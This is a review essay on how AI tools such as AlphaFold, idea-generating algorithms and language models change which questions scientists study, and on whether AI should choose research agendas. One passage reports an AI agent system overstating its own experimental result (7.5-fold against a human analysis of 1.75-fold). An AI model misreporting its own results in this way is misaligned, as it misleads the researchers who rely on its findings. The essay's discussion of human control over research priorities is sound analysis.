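Hao and colleagues used data on 1,883 topics to compare three reasons why AI research might concentrate on certain topics: they are popular, funders favour them, or they have the data that AI needs. AI's share of a topic's papers was almost unrelated to funders' priorities or to how often scientists cited the topic's other papers, with correlations below 0.1. It was more closely related to how often papers on the topic used words such as "data" and "dataset", with a correlation of 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then.

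A link between AI research and data makes sense. A team that wants to train a model to recognise skin cancer needs thousands of labelled photographs, and scientists studying the origin of life have nothing comparable. In Jon Lorsch's comparison with the drunk under the street light, the light for AI research may be a large dataset. Choosing a topic for its data wouldn't be herding, because scientists can do it without caring whether anyone else has chosen the same topic.

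But data availability is only part of the explanation. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between topics, and counting words is a crude way to measure data, especially since AI papers tend to mention their datasets. AI papers also covered a narrower range than other papers among topics with similar amounts of data. Shared vocabulary could explain some of that difference. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what AI itself caused.

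### AlphaFold and the unsolved proteins

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses something closer to an experiment, the release of AlphaFold's protein structure predictions. Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predictions for 365,000 proteins in a free database, which it later expanded to more than 200 million. Biologists learned a great deal from the predictions about proteins whose structures were unknown, but little about those whose structures they already knew.

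Hill and Stein therefore compared how research on the two groups changed. They used a database of about 570,000 important proteins, whose curators link each protein to papers about it. Only 8 per cent of the proteins had a known structure before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein excluded papers on structure itself, leaving research on questions such as what a protein does and how it contributes to disease.

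If papers on the unsolved proteins rose from 1,000 a year to 1,100 while papers on the solved ones fell from 1,000 to 920, the relative increase would be about 20 per cent (1.10/0.92 ≈ 1.20). The actual estimates averaged 16 to 25 per cent and grew over time, and Hill and Stein summarise the range as 15 to 40 per cent. New papers on the unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the predictions helped cause the shift.

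One example is research on how sperm and egg fuse. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

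A 40 per cent increase still leaves the two groups with very unequal attention. If an unsolved protein had previously appeared in one paper every 20 years, it would now appear in one about every 14 years.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules affect a protein. They suggest that biologists may first need to learn what the proteins do. They could also have missed a modest change, because their estimates are noisy, cover only three years and exclude tests that companies keep private.

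Biologists also kept determining structures by experiment at about the same rate as before, often using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. This may be because the experiments are still valuable, but Hill and Stein warn that experts with secure jobs may simply prefer to continue the work they trained for.

### Did AlphaFold reverse the neglect of obscure genes?

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at trends. Before AlphaFold, the share of structural projects aimed at novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued.

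The change was concentrated among proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions and among papers that cited AlphaFold. This makes an unrelated change in biology, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic, a less likely explanation, although Sun and colleagues can't rule it out.

Among papers that use knowledge of protein structures, they also counted those on the genes that Stoeger's model had identified as potentially understudied. They report a 29 per cent relative increase in research on these genes, measured against a projected decline. The actual share of papers on them had been falling and then roughly levelled off. If it would have levelled off anyway, AlphaFold's effect was smaller than this estimate.

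Hill and Stein cite work by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that this widened the gap in citations between scientists. So an AI tool can lead a field to study more things, in this case proteins, while strengthening the Matthew effect, by which already recognized scientists gain more recognition.

### Have language models changed the mix of topics?

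Language models are newer than AlphaFold, and scientists in every field can use them. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured topic diversity by comparing the frequencies of words or scientific terms in random pairs of papers from each year. A pair scores 0 if the two papers use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no terms. A field's diversity is the average score.

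Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily throughout the period, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer scientists concentrating on subjects such as deep learning. AI may therefore have narrowed the field as a popular research topic well before language models could have done so as a tool.

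Diversity also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, largely because standard statements about matters such as licensing and who contributed what make papers on unrelated diseases look more alike. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared. They think similar phrases they missed explain the rest. This is plausible, but they haven't shown it, so a small real decline remains possible. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it.

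Bekkerman and colleagues present their results as evidence against an "AI paradox" they attribute to Hao's group: that AI makes scientists more productive at the expense of research quality. But the paradox Hao's group described is that AI helps individual scientists succeed while narrowing the range of topics studied, and most of Bekkerman's measures, such as vocabulary and paper layout, don't test this.

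The narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe could easily be too small to detect even with the diversity measure. If one paper in ten used AI, only one random pair in a hundred would consist of two AI papers. If those pairs were 5 per cent closer than others, the average distance between papers in the field would fall by 0.05 per cent.

The measure isn't very sensitive to crowding. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally popular topics, and a pair of papers scores 0.80 if they share a topic and 0.97 if they don't. If scientists abandoned half the topics, the chance that a random pair shared one would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and the average score would fall by only 0.00017. A flat line on Bekkerman's graph therefore rules out a dramatic change in what papers are about, but not the loss of many small topics.

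### Why some tools narrow research and others widen it

The studies can all be right, because they compare different things. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, mostly from before language models. Hill and Stein followed one tool's effect on particular proteins, and Bekkerman and colleagues followed whole fields over time. The classifications also differ. Hao and colleagues used a model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so if a biologist consulted an AlphaFold prediction but mentioned it only in the main text, the paper would count as non-AI. Some of the widening that Hill and Stein observed may therefore have occurred in papers that Hao and colleagues counted as non-AI.

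Sun and colleagues argue that a tool's effect on problem choice depends on where it most improves the chance of success. Suppose a familiar protein offers a 60 per cent chance of a result worth 1, and an unfamiliar one a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 2. The familiar protein is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.6 against 0.4. The table shows how two imaginary tools would change these values.

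| | Familiar protein: chance of success | Familiar protein: expected value | Unfamiliar protein: chance of success | Unfamiliar protein: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 90% | 0.90 | 22% | 0.44 |
| Tool that helps most where data are scarce | 66% | 0.66 | 40% | 0.80 |

Both tools make both projects more likely to succeed, but only the second tool gives a scientist a reason to switch to the unfamiliar protein. Sun and colleagues call the first kind of tool "data-reinforcing" and the second "frontier-expanding".

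AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, but it can make good predictions for proteins that don't closely resemble any of them. It therefore gave biologists information where they had little, whereas a model trained to diagnose a disease from scans is useful only where somebody has already collected scans.

New data can change a tool's effect, as happened with molecular replacement, an older laboratory technique that uses a known protein structure as a template for working out a similar one. It used to favour proteins with well-studied relatives. According to Hill and Stein, the use of templates rose sharply after AlphaFold, mainly for proteins that had no similar experimental structure. The technique became more useful for exploring because biologists had templates for almost every protein.

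If Sun and colleagues are right, a general language model could either narrow or widen the range of problems scientists choose. It was trained on much more text about TP53 than about an obscure gene, so its advice on TP53 is probably better. But an expert on TP53 may already know most of what it produces, while a newcomer to the obscure gene might learn a lot from a few scattered facts that would have taken weeks to find. Researchers could test this by giving some laboratories access to a model and seeing whether it improved their experiments more on familiar genes or on neglected ones.

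## Algorithms designed to propose what scientists overlook

AlphaFold's designers wanted to predict the shapes of proteins, and its influence on which proteins biologists study was a side effect. Other researchers have built algorithms specifically to suggest research questions, so they have had to decide whether a good suggestion is a question that scientists are about to ask, one that will attract many citations, or a promising one that nobody is likely to think of. Depending on that decision, algorithms that draw on the same published papers suggest very different questions.

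### Predicting what scientists will study next

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built an algorithm that can propose either what scientists are likely to study or what they are likely to overlook. It searches for materials with a useful property, such as thermoelectricity (turning heat into electricity), and for existing drugs that might treat a particular disease.

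The algorithm uses a network of authors, materials and properties. Each paper connects its authors and the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. Drugs count as materials, and treating a disease counts as a property. The algorithm takes random walks through the network. It starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, moves to an author or material in that paper, picks another paper with that author or material, and continues for up to 20 steps.

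Suppose a physicist has published one paper on thermoelectricity and another on a compound that nobody has tested for thermoelectricity. A walk can go from thermoelectricity to the physicist and then to the compound, which represents a connection she could easily make. A walk can also step from one co-author to another, which represents a conversation. If many walks join a property to a material, many scientists are well placed to connect the two.

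Sourati and Evans ran 250,000 walks for each property, treated each walk as a sentence, and used a standard text-analysis technique to find the materials that often appeared near the property. To test the algorithm, they gave it only papers published before 2001 and had it pick 50 materials from about 100,000 compounds for each of three electrical properties. By the end of 2018, its predictions had proved about twice as accurate, on average, as those of an earlier algorithm that used only the words in abstracts. For COVID-19, 42 per cent of the treatments and vaccines it picked at the start of 2020 had entered clinical trials by July 2021, compared with 12 per cent of those picked by the text-only algorithm and about 7 per cent of all the drugs considered.

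These tests use a generous definition of discovery. A material counted as discovered once a paper mentioned it alongside words related to the property, and a COVID-19 drug counted if it entered a trial, whatever the result. So the tests show that the algorithm predicts what scientists will investigate, but they are weaker evidence that the ideas are right.

Information about authors also explains only part of the improvement, since a version that ignored authors still did much better than the text-only method. In a separate check with a different kind of model, adding authors raised the accuracy for thermoelectric materials from 48 to 62 per cent.

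### Turning away from the crowd

An algorithm that can tell which ideas are within scientists' reach can also search for those that aren't. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Sourati and Evans, 2022) bases this approach on the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people having different information and thinking independently.

Their method gives each material two scores. One is its distance from the property, measured by the shortest path through the network of authors. The other is its plausibility, based on how similarly the literature uses the words for the material and the property. A setting called β, which runs from −1 to 1, determines how the scores are combined. In simplified form, the total is

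(1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance.

At a value of zero, only plausibility matters. Negative values favour materials close to the experts, and positive values favour distant ones. At either extreme, plausibility doesn't count.

Suppose compound X scores 1.5 for plausibility and −1 for distance, and compound Y scores 1.2 for plausibility and 1 for distance. With β at −0.2, X ranks higher, by 1.4 to 0.76. With the same evidence but β at 0.2, Y ranks higher, by 1.16 to 1.0.

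The information scientist Don Swanson once did something similar by hand. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood, and another group reported that fish oil thins the blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes such unfamiliar but understandable ideas from predictions that no human scientist could understand.

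As Sourati and Evans raised β, scientists went on to study fewer of the algorithm's suggestions and, for most properties, took longer to reach the ones they did study. With β above 0.4, none of the suggestions for COVID-19 had entered a trial by the end of the study. One would expect this pattern whether the algorithm was finding overlooked opportunities or bad ideas.

To tell the difference without waiting for experiments, Sourati and Evans scored the suggestions using scientific theory. For thermoelectricity, they used calculations of a material's power factor, which measures how well it can generate electricity from a temperature difference. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's target proteins were to the proteins involved in the disease in a network of known protein interactions. They had these scores for 178 of their 404 properties.

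The average scores generally did not fall until β was nearly 0.4, although the share of suggestions that scientists later studied had fallen much earlier. If scientists had already been choosing the best candidates, the scores should have fallen as the algorithm moved away from their choices. In the cases examined, the average scores even rose above the average for the discoveries scientists published. The most promising range for β was 0.2 to 0.3.

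This is some of the better evidence that scientists miss good opportunities, but the scores leave out much of what makes a candidate useful. A good thermoelectric material must also conduct heat poorly, which the power factor doesn't measure. A drug that acts near a disease's proteins could make the disease worse. Experts may also have avoided some candidates because they were toxic, unstable or expensive. Sourati and Evans consider the scores conservative because they rest on accepted theory, which scientists could have used themselves. They may be right about surprising discoveries, but their argument doesn't address these practical problems.

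### Forecasting which topics will be cited

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) built a network of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, linking two concepts if a paper's title or abstract mentioned both. They then trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would collect at least 100 citations within three years.

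Gu and Krenn tested the model on pairs that were still unlinked in 2019. It ranked a pair that went on to reach 100 citations above one that didn't about 95 per cent of the time. But most pairs never appear together in a paper, so a model can do well on this test by predicting which pairs scientists will study. Gu and Krenn therefore also tested it on only the pairs that scientists did go on to study, comparing those with at least 100 citations with those with five or fewer. On this test it ranked the more cited pair higher only a little over 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

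The model's top choice from about 694 million unlinked pairs was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell". Gu and Krenn call this a very high-risk bet. It looks more like a pairing of two popular subjects than a research question.

Following such forecasts could strengthen herding, partly because the model adds up the citations of every paper on a pair. Twenty papers with five citations each count as much as one paper with a hundred, so a topic can become "high-impact" just because many people work on it.

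Suppose ten laboratories are working on each of ten equally good questions. A forecast ranks one question first, and three laboratories from each of the other nine switch to it. The top-ranked question now has 37 laboratories, and the others have seven each. It will probably collect the most citations, so the forecast will seem to have been right, and a model trained on the new papers will learn to recommend similar questions.

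Gu and Krenn suggest using the forecasts more adventurously, by looking for pairs of concepts that have a high predicted impact even though they are dissimilar or little studied. They can also restrict the suggestions to particular scientists' interests, which would keep scientists from all receiving the same one. But a model with this target will still undervalue a good question that few people take up.

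### Getting a language model to vary its ideas

Instructions can help a language model propose ideas that scientists overlook. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. Each person or session produced ten ideas for fitness products, and GPT-4o then sorted all the ideas by type of exercise or health goal, by psychological need and by form of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

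Telling the model to answer as a different fitness entrepreneur in each session raised the total to 164. Drawing the characters at random from a large collection instead, including a retired politician and an ink chemist, raised it to 208, the same as for people. Deng and colleagues suggest that famous innovators have too much in common in the model's training text.

Random characters made the sessions differ more from one another but made the ideas within each session more alike. The researchers countered this by having the model list ten short titles, then revise them to be bolder and more distinct before writing them up. In a comparison of 83 people with 83 sessions, this method and the random characters together produced 240 combinations, while people produced 196. Similar instructions didn't help people.

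Newer models may need this help more. The first ideas from each group of ten sessions covered an average of 8.7 categories with GPT-4o and 4.2 with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, against 14.3 for people. The lowest possible number is three.

The study concerned fitness products rather than research questions, and it measured variety but not quality. The variety came largely from the random characters, much as most of the variety in Zhong's study of research proposals came from assigned topics. An ink chemist may be little help in immunology, though a set of characters based on different specialists might help.

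In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the crowd-avoiding approach to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training method or a way of testing a model. One model learned which blocks plausibly belong together in a paper, and another learned which combinations existing groups of authors were likely to propose. The system ranked all 3.4 million possible sets of three blocks, favouring plausible combinations that seemed unlikely to be proposed. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned the top 300 into short proposals.

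By one measure of variety, the algorithm's 300 proposals contained effectively 225 different ideas. When Claude chose the combinations itself, the number was only 57 if it made each choice in a separate request, but 198 if it made all 300 in a single request and could see its earlier choices. Most of the gain in variety was therefore available without the algorithm.

An unusual idea may become more conventional as it is researched. Artiles and colleagues had an AI system refine ten ideas from each method, run small experiments and write reports. Two of the ten ideas Claude had chosen concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten resulting reports centred on it. None of the crowd-avoiding ideas shifted towards interpretability. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas, so an independent replication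 would be useful.

### Tests in the laboratory

Sourati and Evans did no laboratory tests of the overlooked hypotheses their algorithm proposed. The closest laboratory results come from AI systems that were asked for new ideas but had no rule for avoiding ones scientists were likely to pursue anyway.

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells while sparing healthy ones. Of the first 12 pairs tested, three worked together better than the pairs used for comparison. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 57 per cent. After seeing these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, and three had positive scores, a weaker test than beating the comparison pairs. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that discusses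 the experiment, notes that researchers have done little to compare AI hypotheses with those of experts.

*Robin* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that proposed treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy central vision. In one round, researchers tested ten of its suggestions on cells from the back of the eye. Ripasudil, a drug approved for glaucoma in Japan, made the cells better at engulfing debris. The increase was 7.5-fold in the AI's analysis but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. The smaller effect may still be useful, but the difference shows why people should check an AI system's analysis of its own ideas. Trying an existing eye drug on another eye disease is a fairly short step, so an algorithm designed to propose what scientists overlook might not have chosen it.

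Other proposals have failed. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited three hypotheses about radiation biology from an AI system called Kosmos, and two did not hold up.

### Untouched for good reason?

One obvious objection to all these methods is that scientists may have left a question alone because it isn't worth asking. Novelty is also easy to produce. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, combinations picked at random were the most varied. Human reviewers still gave them a respectable average quality rating of 3.75, against 4.03 for both the crowd-avoiding ideas and Claude's. But Claude had written up all the combinations, and it can probably make almost anything sound reasonable.

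The difference was clearer after the small experiments. When an AI judge compared the reports, the random ideas ranked above about 30 per cent of the others on average, while the crowd-avoiding ideas ranked above 63 per cent. There were only ten ideas of each kind, and the judge agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time. Still, the result suggests that checking for plausibility removes many of the worthless ideas that a search for novelty alone would let through.

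Artiles and colleagues also trained their system only on papers from before 2025 and checked its choices against papers published that year. Those papers contained 1,411 new combinations. A random list of 10,000 combinations would include about 12 of them. A list based on plausibility alone included 29, and one that also gave moderate weight to avoiding the crowd included 40. The number fell to 16 with more weight on avoidance and to zero with a very high weight. As in the work on materials and drugs, the evidence best supports avoiding the crowd in moderation.

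A one-year test can't show whether the more remote ideas are any good, because nobody was expected to reach them within a year. Zhong's reviewers thought proposals unlike any later paper were less likely to succeed, but they were also judging untested ideas. Laboratories could test this by taking hypotheses from both ends of the β scale, matching them on theoretical merit, and running the experiments without knowing which end each came from. If the overlooked hypotheses succeeded about as often as the others, scientists would have had little scientific reason to avoid them.

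Scientists also leave some questions untouched for ethical reasons. Artiles and colleagues warn that their system can't distinguish an idea nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid because it is dangerous. In a field such as virology, a search for unexplored combinations could suggest experiments that scientists have agreed not to do.

Even a good overlooked hypothesis needs somebody willing to work on it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they considered these less novel. Their willingness depended about two and a half times as much on an idea's chance of being true as on its novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret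 this as risk aversion, but even scientists indifferent to risk would prefer ideas that are more likely to be true, because those ideas are worth more on average if everything else is equal. Whatever the reason, an algorithm trained to suggest ideas that scientists say they would adopt would probably lead them back to familiar questions.

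## Does the record count against leaving the research agenda to people?

If scientists prefer familiar ideas even when an algorithm offers them unusual ones, one might conclude that machines should choose the questions instead. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Scientists choose questions too cautiously.
2. Their caution costs the world discoveries.
3. The cause lies in scientists themselves, not in rules that funders and employers could change.
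4. AI systems would choose better.

### Why the argument needs all four premises

If scientists aren't too cautious, their many familiar projects were mostly good choices and give no reason to stop letting them set the research agenda. If they are too cautious but this does little harm, changing who sets the agenda may do more harm than the caution does. When one laboratory passes over a good question and another takes it up a year later, the work is delayed by a year, which may not justify such a change.

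If the rules make scientists cautious, funders could change the rules and still let scientists choose their problems. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, blames scientists' caution on the pressures of funding and tenure. Requarth cites a 2015 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in which 69 per cent said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. The survey is only modest evidence about the cause, since people tend to blame the system before themselves.

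Funders would have to agree to hand the agenda to AI, which is a much bigger change than longer grants or a lottery. So even if decades of this complaint suggest that funders won't change their rules, that is no reason to prefer AI to those smaller reforms.

Even if AI systems would choose research questions better than today's scientists do, handing them the choice could be a mistake, because other reforms might help more. Nobody has real scores for the value of the discoveries that each way of choosing would produce, but suppose scientists under today's rules scored 60, AI systems 65, scientists under better rules 70, and scientists with AI advice 75. Handing the choice to AI systems would then be an improvement, but a smaller one than either changing the rules or giving scientists AI advice.

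An argument with four premises can also be weaker than it feels. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four are true (0.8⁴).

Direct evidence that AI systems choose research problems better than people do under any workable rules, with or without AI advice, would avoid most of these difficulties. It would support handing over the choice even if scientists had never been cautious, so the history of cautious research would be irrelevant.

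### How much choice people want to hand over

Kitano, who wants machines to choose their own topics, comes closest to making the whole argument. Other advocates of automation would give machines less control. King helped build Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam kept a set of rival hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the hypotheses' probabilities, but people had chosen the subject. King expects machines to transform science, yet he writes that people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

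In Fujimura's experiment, a person described the research area and AI agents chose the questions. Over 13 development runs, changes to the description's wording coincided with large shifts in the topics the agents proposed and chose. If the wording caused those shifts, whoever writes the description still has much control over the agenda.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI can generate hypotheses with little effort, the scarce resources are the money and laboratory time to test them. They propose an economy in which human researchers and AI agents negotiate and trade for these resources. Such a system would spread the choice of questions among many people and machines, but the people who designed and funded the market would still have much influence. Tomašev and colleagues say that directing the market towards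 the public good would take deliberate design.

At OpenAI, one of the heaviest users of AI agents, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August 2026, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output.

That share may understate the agents' influence, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. An agent can recommend a project in one line and then write thousands of lines of code to carry it out. The statement is also the company's own account of its practice. OpenAI may keep people in charge because its agents plan badly, because it worries about safety, or both, so the policy isn't evidence that people choose better.

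### If AI inherits the bias

Opponents of letting AI systems choose research problems can use the same record to argue that people should go on choosing, because AI systems learn from papers by cautious scientists and so inherit their caution. This argument also lacks a comparison between the choices AI systems make and those people make.

Suppose the evidence justifies following up an obscure gene in 20 of every 100 cases, but scientists do so in only 5, and a model trained on their papers does so in 8. The model has inherited their bias but chooses better than they do. If it followed up obscure genes in only 2 cases, it would have exaggerated the bias and would choose worse than they do. The model inherits the bias in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't show which chooses better. The experiments so far don't settle which case is more realistic. When recalling references, models exaggerated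 scientists' preference for famous papers, but when generating ideas, they proposed new connections far more often than scientists did.

An inherited bias might also be easier to correct, because a developer can change a model's instructions in an afternoon, while a profession may take a generation to change its habits. But the developer would need to know the right number, which is 20 in this example. Nobody knows the equivalent number for most of science, and a developer who wrongly aimed for 60 would spread that mistake to every user at once.

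Some of a model's biases have sources other than scientists' caution. Developers adjust models after their initial training to produce answers that people prefer, and Krishnan (2026) says in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that this pushes the output towards consensus. He also thinks the McNamara fallacy, the habit of valuing what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest, influences which problems AI scientists work on.

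Krishnan adds that the text used to train models leaves out failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of a laboratory. This could give people an advantage, because a chemist may hear at a conference about a reaction that other groups tried and abandoned without publishing. But Krishnan regards these as faults in how developers build AI scientists, and he proposes remedies, including a central register of AI-generated hypotheses. He argues against relying on current designs but accepts that they already work as co-scientists.

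### Monocultures

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry more about everyone relying on the same kind of tool. They compare this to monoculture in farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one disease.

In a "monoculture of knowing", questions that suit AI tools crowd out the others. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers began to rely more on asking people about their behaviour and less on measuring it, because questionnaires are easy to put online. In a "monoculture of knowers", AI tools replace people with different training and experiences, and the tools reflect the outlook of their makers and training data. Scientists may not notice either change, and may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are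 exploring only those that AI can help test.

Messeri and Crockett don't oppose all use of AI in science, but they doubt that better models would remove the risk, because it comes from how widely scientists use the tools and how much they trust them. Their warning is plausible, but they don't estimate how much narrowing to expect. They also point out that scientists were once so alike in background that they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one. People can therefore create a monoculture without AI, and we would need to know whether science would be narrower with AI or without it.

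### Ten laboratories and one adviser

Shared advice can narrow research even if it is no more cautious than the people it replaces. Suppose each of ten laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of taking up a neglected question, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If all ten laboratories follow the same recommendation from one model, and the model has the same 10 per cent chance of picking the question, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody works on it and a 10 per cent chance that all ten do. The average number of laboratories working on it is still one in both cases.

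If ten laboratories each pick ten of 100 neglected questions at random, together they will cover about 65, compared with ten if they all use the same list of ten.

To match the independent laboratories on this measure, the model would have to pick any given neglected question 65 per cent of the time, six and a half times as often as a typical laboratory does. Partial reliance on the model does less damage. If five laboratories follow it and five decide for themselves, the chance that at least one takes up the question is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶).

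However, real laboratories aren't independent, because their scientists read the same journals and apply to the same funders. If the ten laboratories behaved like two herds of five, the chance would be only 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and switching to a shared model would reduce it by much less than in the first calculation.

A shared model also doesn't have to give every laboratory the same answer. If it drew a fresh answer for each one, with a 10 per cent chance of the neglected question each time, the figure would return to 65 per cent. If it kept track of its advice and gave each laboratory a different ten questions, the laboratories would cover all 100, which independent scientists would almost never manage. Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems might make up for the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods, so they don't base their case for human choice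 on the narrowing.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Several researchers want AI to change which questions people consider while leaving the decision to people. Sourati and Evans, for example, accept that scientists overlook good questions, but propose giving them different suggestions rather than replacing them.

In *AI in Science*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also expect AI to work alongside scientists. They treat human judgement as indispensable for some tasks, such as weighing conflicting aims or guessing at explanations for surprising facts, especially where data are scarce.

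One of their examples shows how people and AI can find a question together. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan knew that a defendant's appearance helped predict whether an American judge would release him before trial, but not which features mattered. They had an algorithm gradually alter mug shots to make release more likely, then asked people what had changed. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller, which gave the researchers hypotheses to test. Anyone might have thought of grooming, but an unaided researcher would probably have missed the fullness of the face.

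Agrawal and colleagues assume that good judgement will remain hard for AI over about ten years, and they don't rule out machines acquiring it eventually. Citing them as having found that people choose questions better would be a mistake.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast their view with a more ambitious one from Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and much more when they later redesigned their factories. In a science redesigned around AI, algorithms would generate hypotheses and search for cases that break existing theories. Agrawal and colleagues worry that scientists would then understand only fragments of the AI's model of the world. That would make it harder for people to keep control of the agenda, because a scientist who doesn't understand why a question is promising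 can do little more than accept it on trust or reject it.

### Choosing well and being entitled to choose

So far the dispute has been about who would choose research problems better, but people may also have a right to choose them. A record of caution doesn't affect that right, just as citizens don't lose the vote after voting unwisely for decades.

Heidari and Mohseni use elections to make a similar point. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think decisions about research priorities get their authority in the same way, so an AI system shouldn't make those decisions for people even if it could predict exactly what they valued.

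This argument is stronger for some choices than for others. How a funder should divide its money between a rare childhood disease and back pain depends partly on what people care about, and no experiment can settle that. Once the funder has chosen the childhood disease, which of 200 genes to test first depends mainly on what is likely to work, and a poor record at such decisions is a good reason to take advice or delegate. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices, but they want a named researcher to answer for each research question, give reasons for pursuing it, and have real power to reject what an AI system proposes.

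The argument also isn't a defence of scientists' present freedom. Scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, which Heidari and Mohseni see as a reason to include more of those people. A wider public might make bolder or more cautious choices than scientists do. Patients who preferred research on familiar treatments might be entitled to that choice even if it led to fewer discoveries.

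People entitled to choose can also delegate. A government may let an independent central bank set interest rates and later take the power back. A community could similarly let AI systems choose the questions in one area of research for ten years and then review the results. But it could take the choice back only if enough people still knew how to choose research questions. Heidari and Mohseni want junior researchers to practise this without AI until they can do it well.
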